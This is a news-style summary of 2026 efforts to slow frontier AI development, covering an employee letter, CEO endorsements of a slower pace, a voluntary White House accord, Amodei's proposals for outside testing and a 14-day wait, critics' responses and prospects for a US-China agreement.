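In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the world had no technical or political tools for deliberately slowing progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Two months later, on 12 September, the leaders of the four largest AI developers went further and endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, warned that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

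At the end of the month, six companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord was voluntary, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

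In his November essay, Amodei proposed making some commitments law. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic has already brought in such evaluators. It also promised, as an experiment, that whenever a model advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones.

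Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop. Lifland considers the 14 days useful practice, but calculates that Anthropic's other step, a six-week delay to one pretraining run, would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

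Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He believes companies can build AI safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He does want some agreement with China, and in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranks the possibilities by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but no treaty yet limits how fast either country's AI may improve itself.
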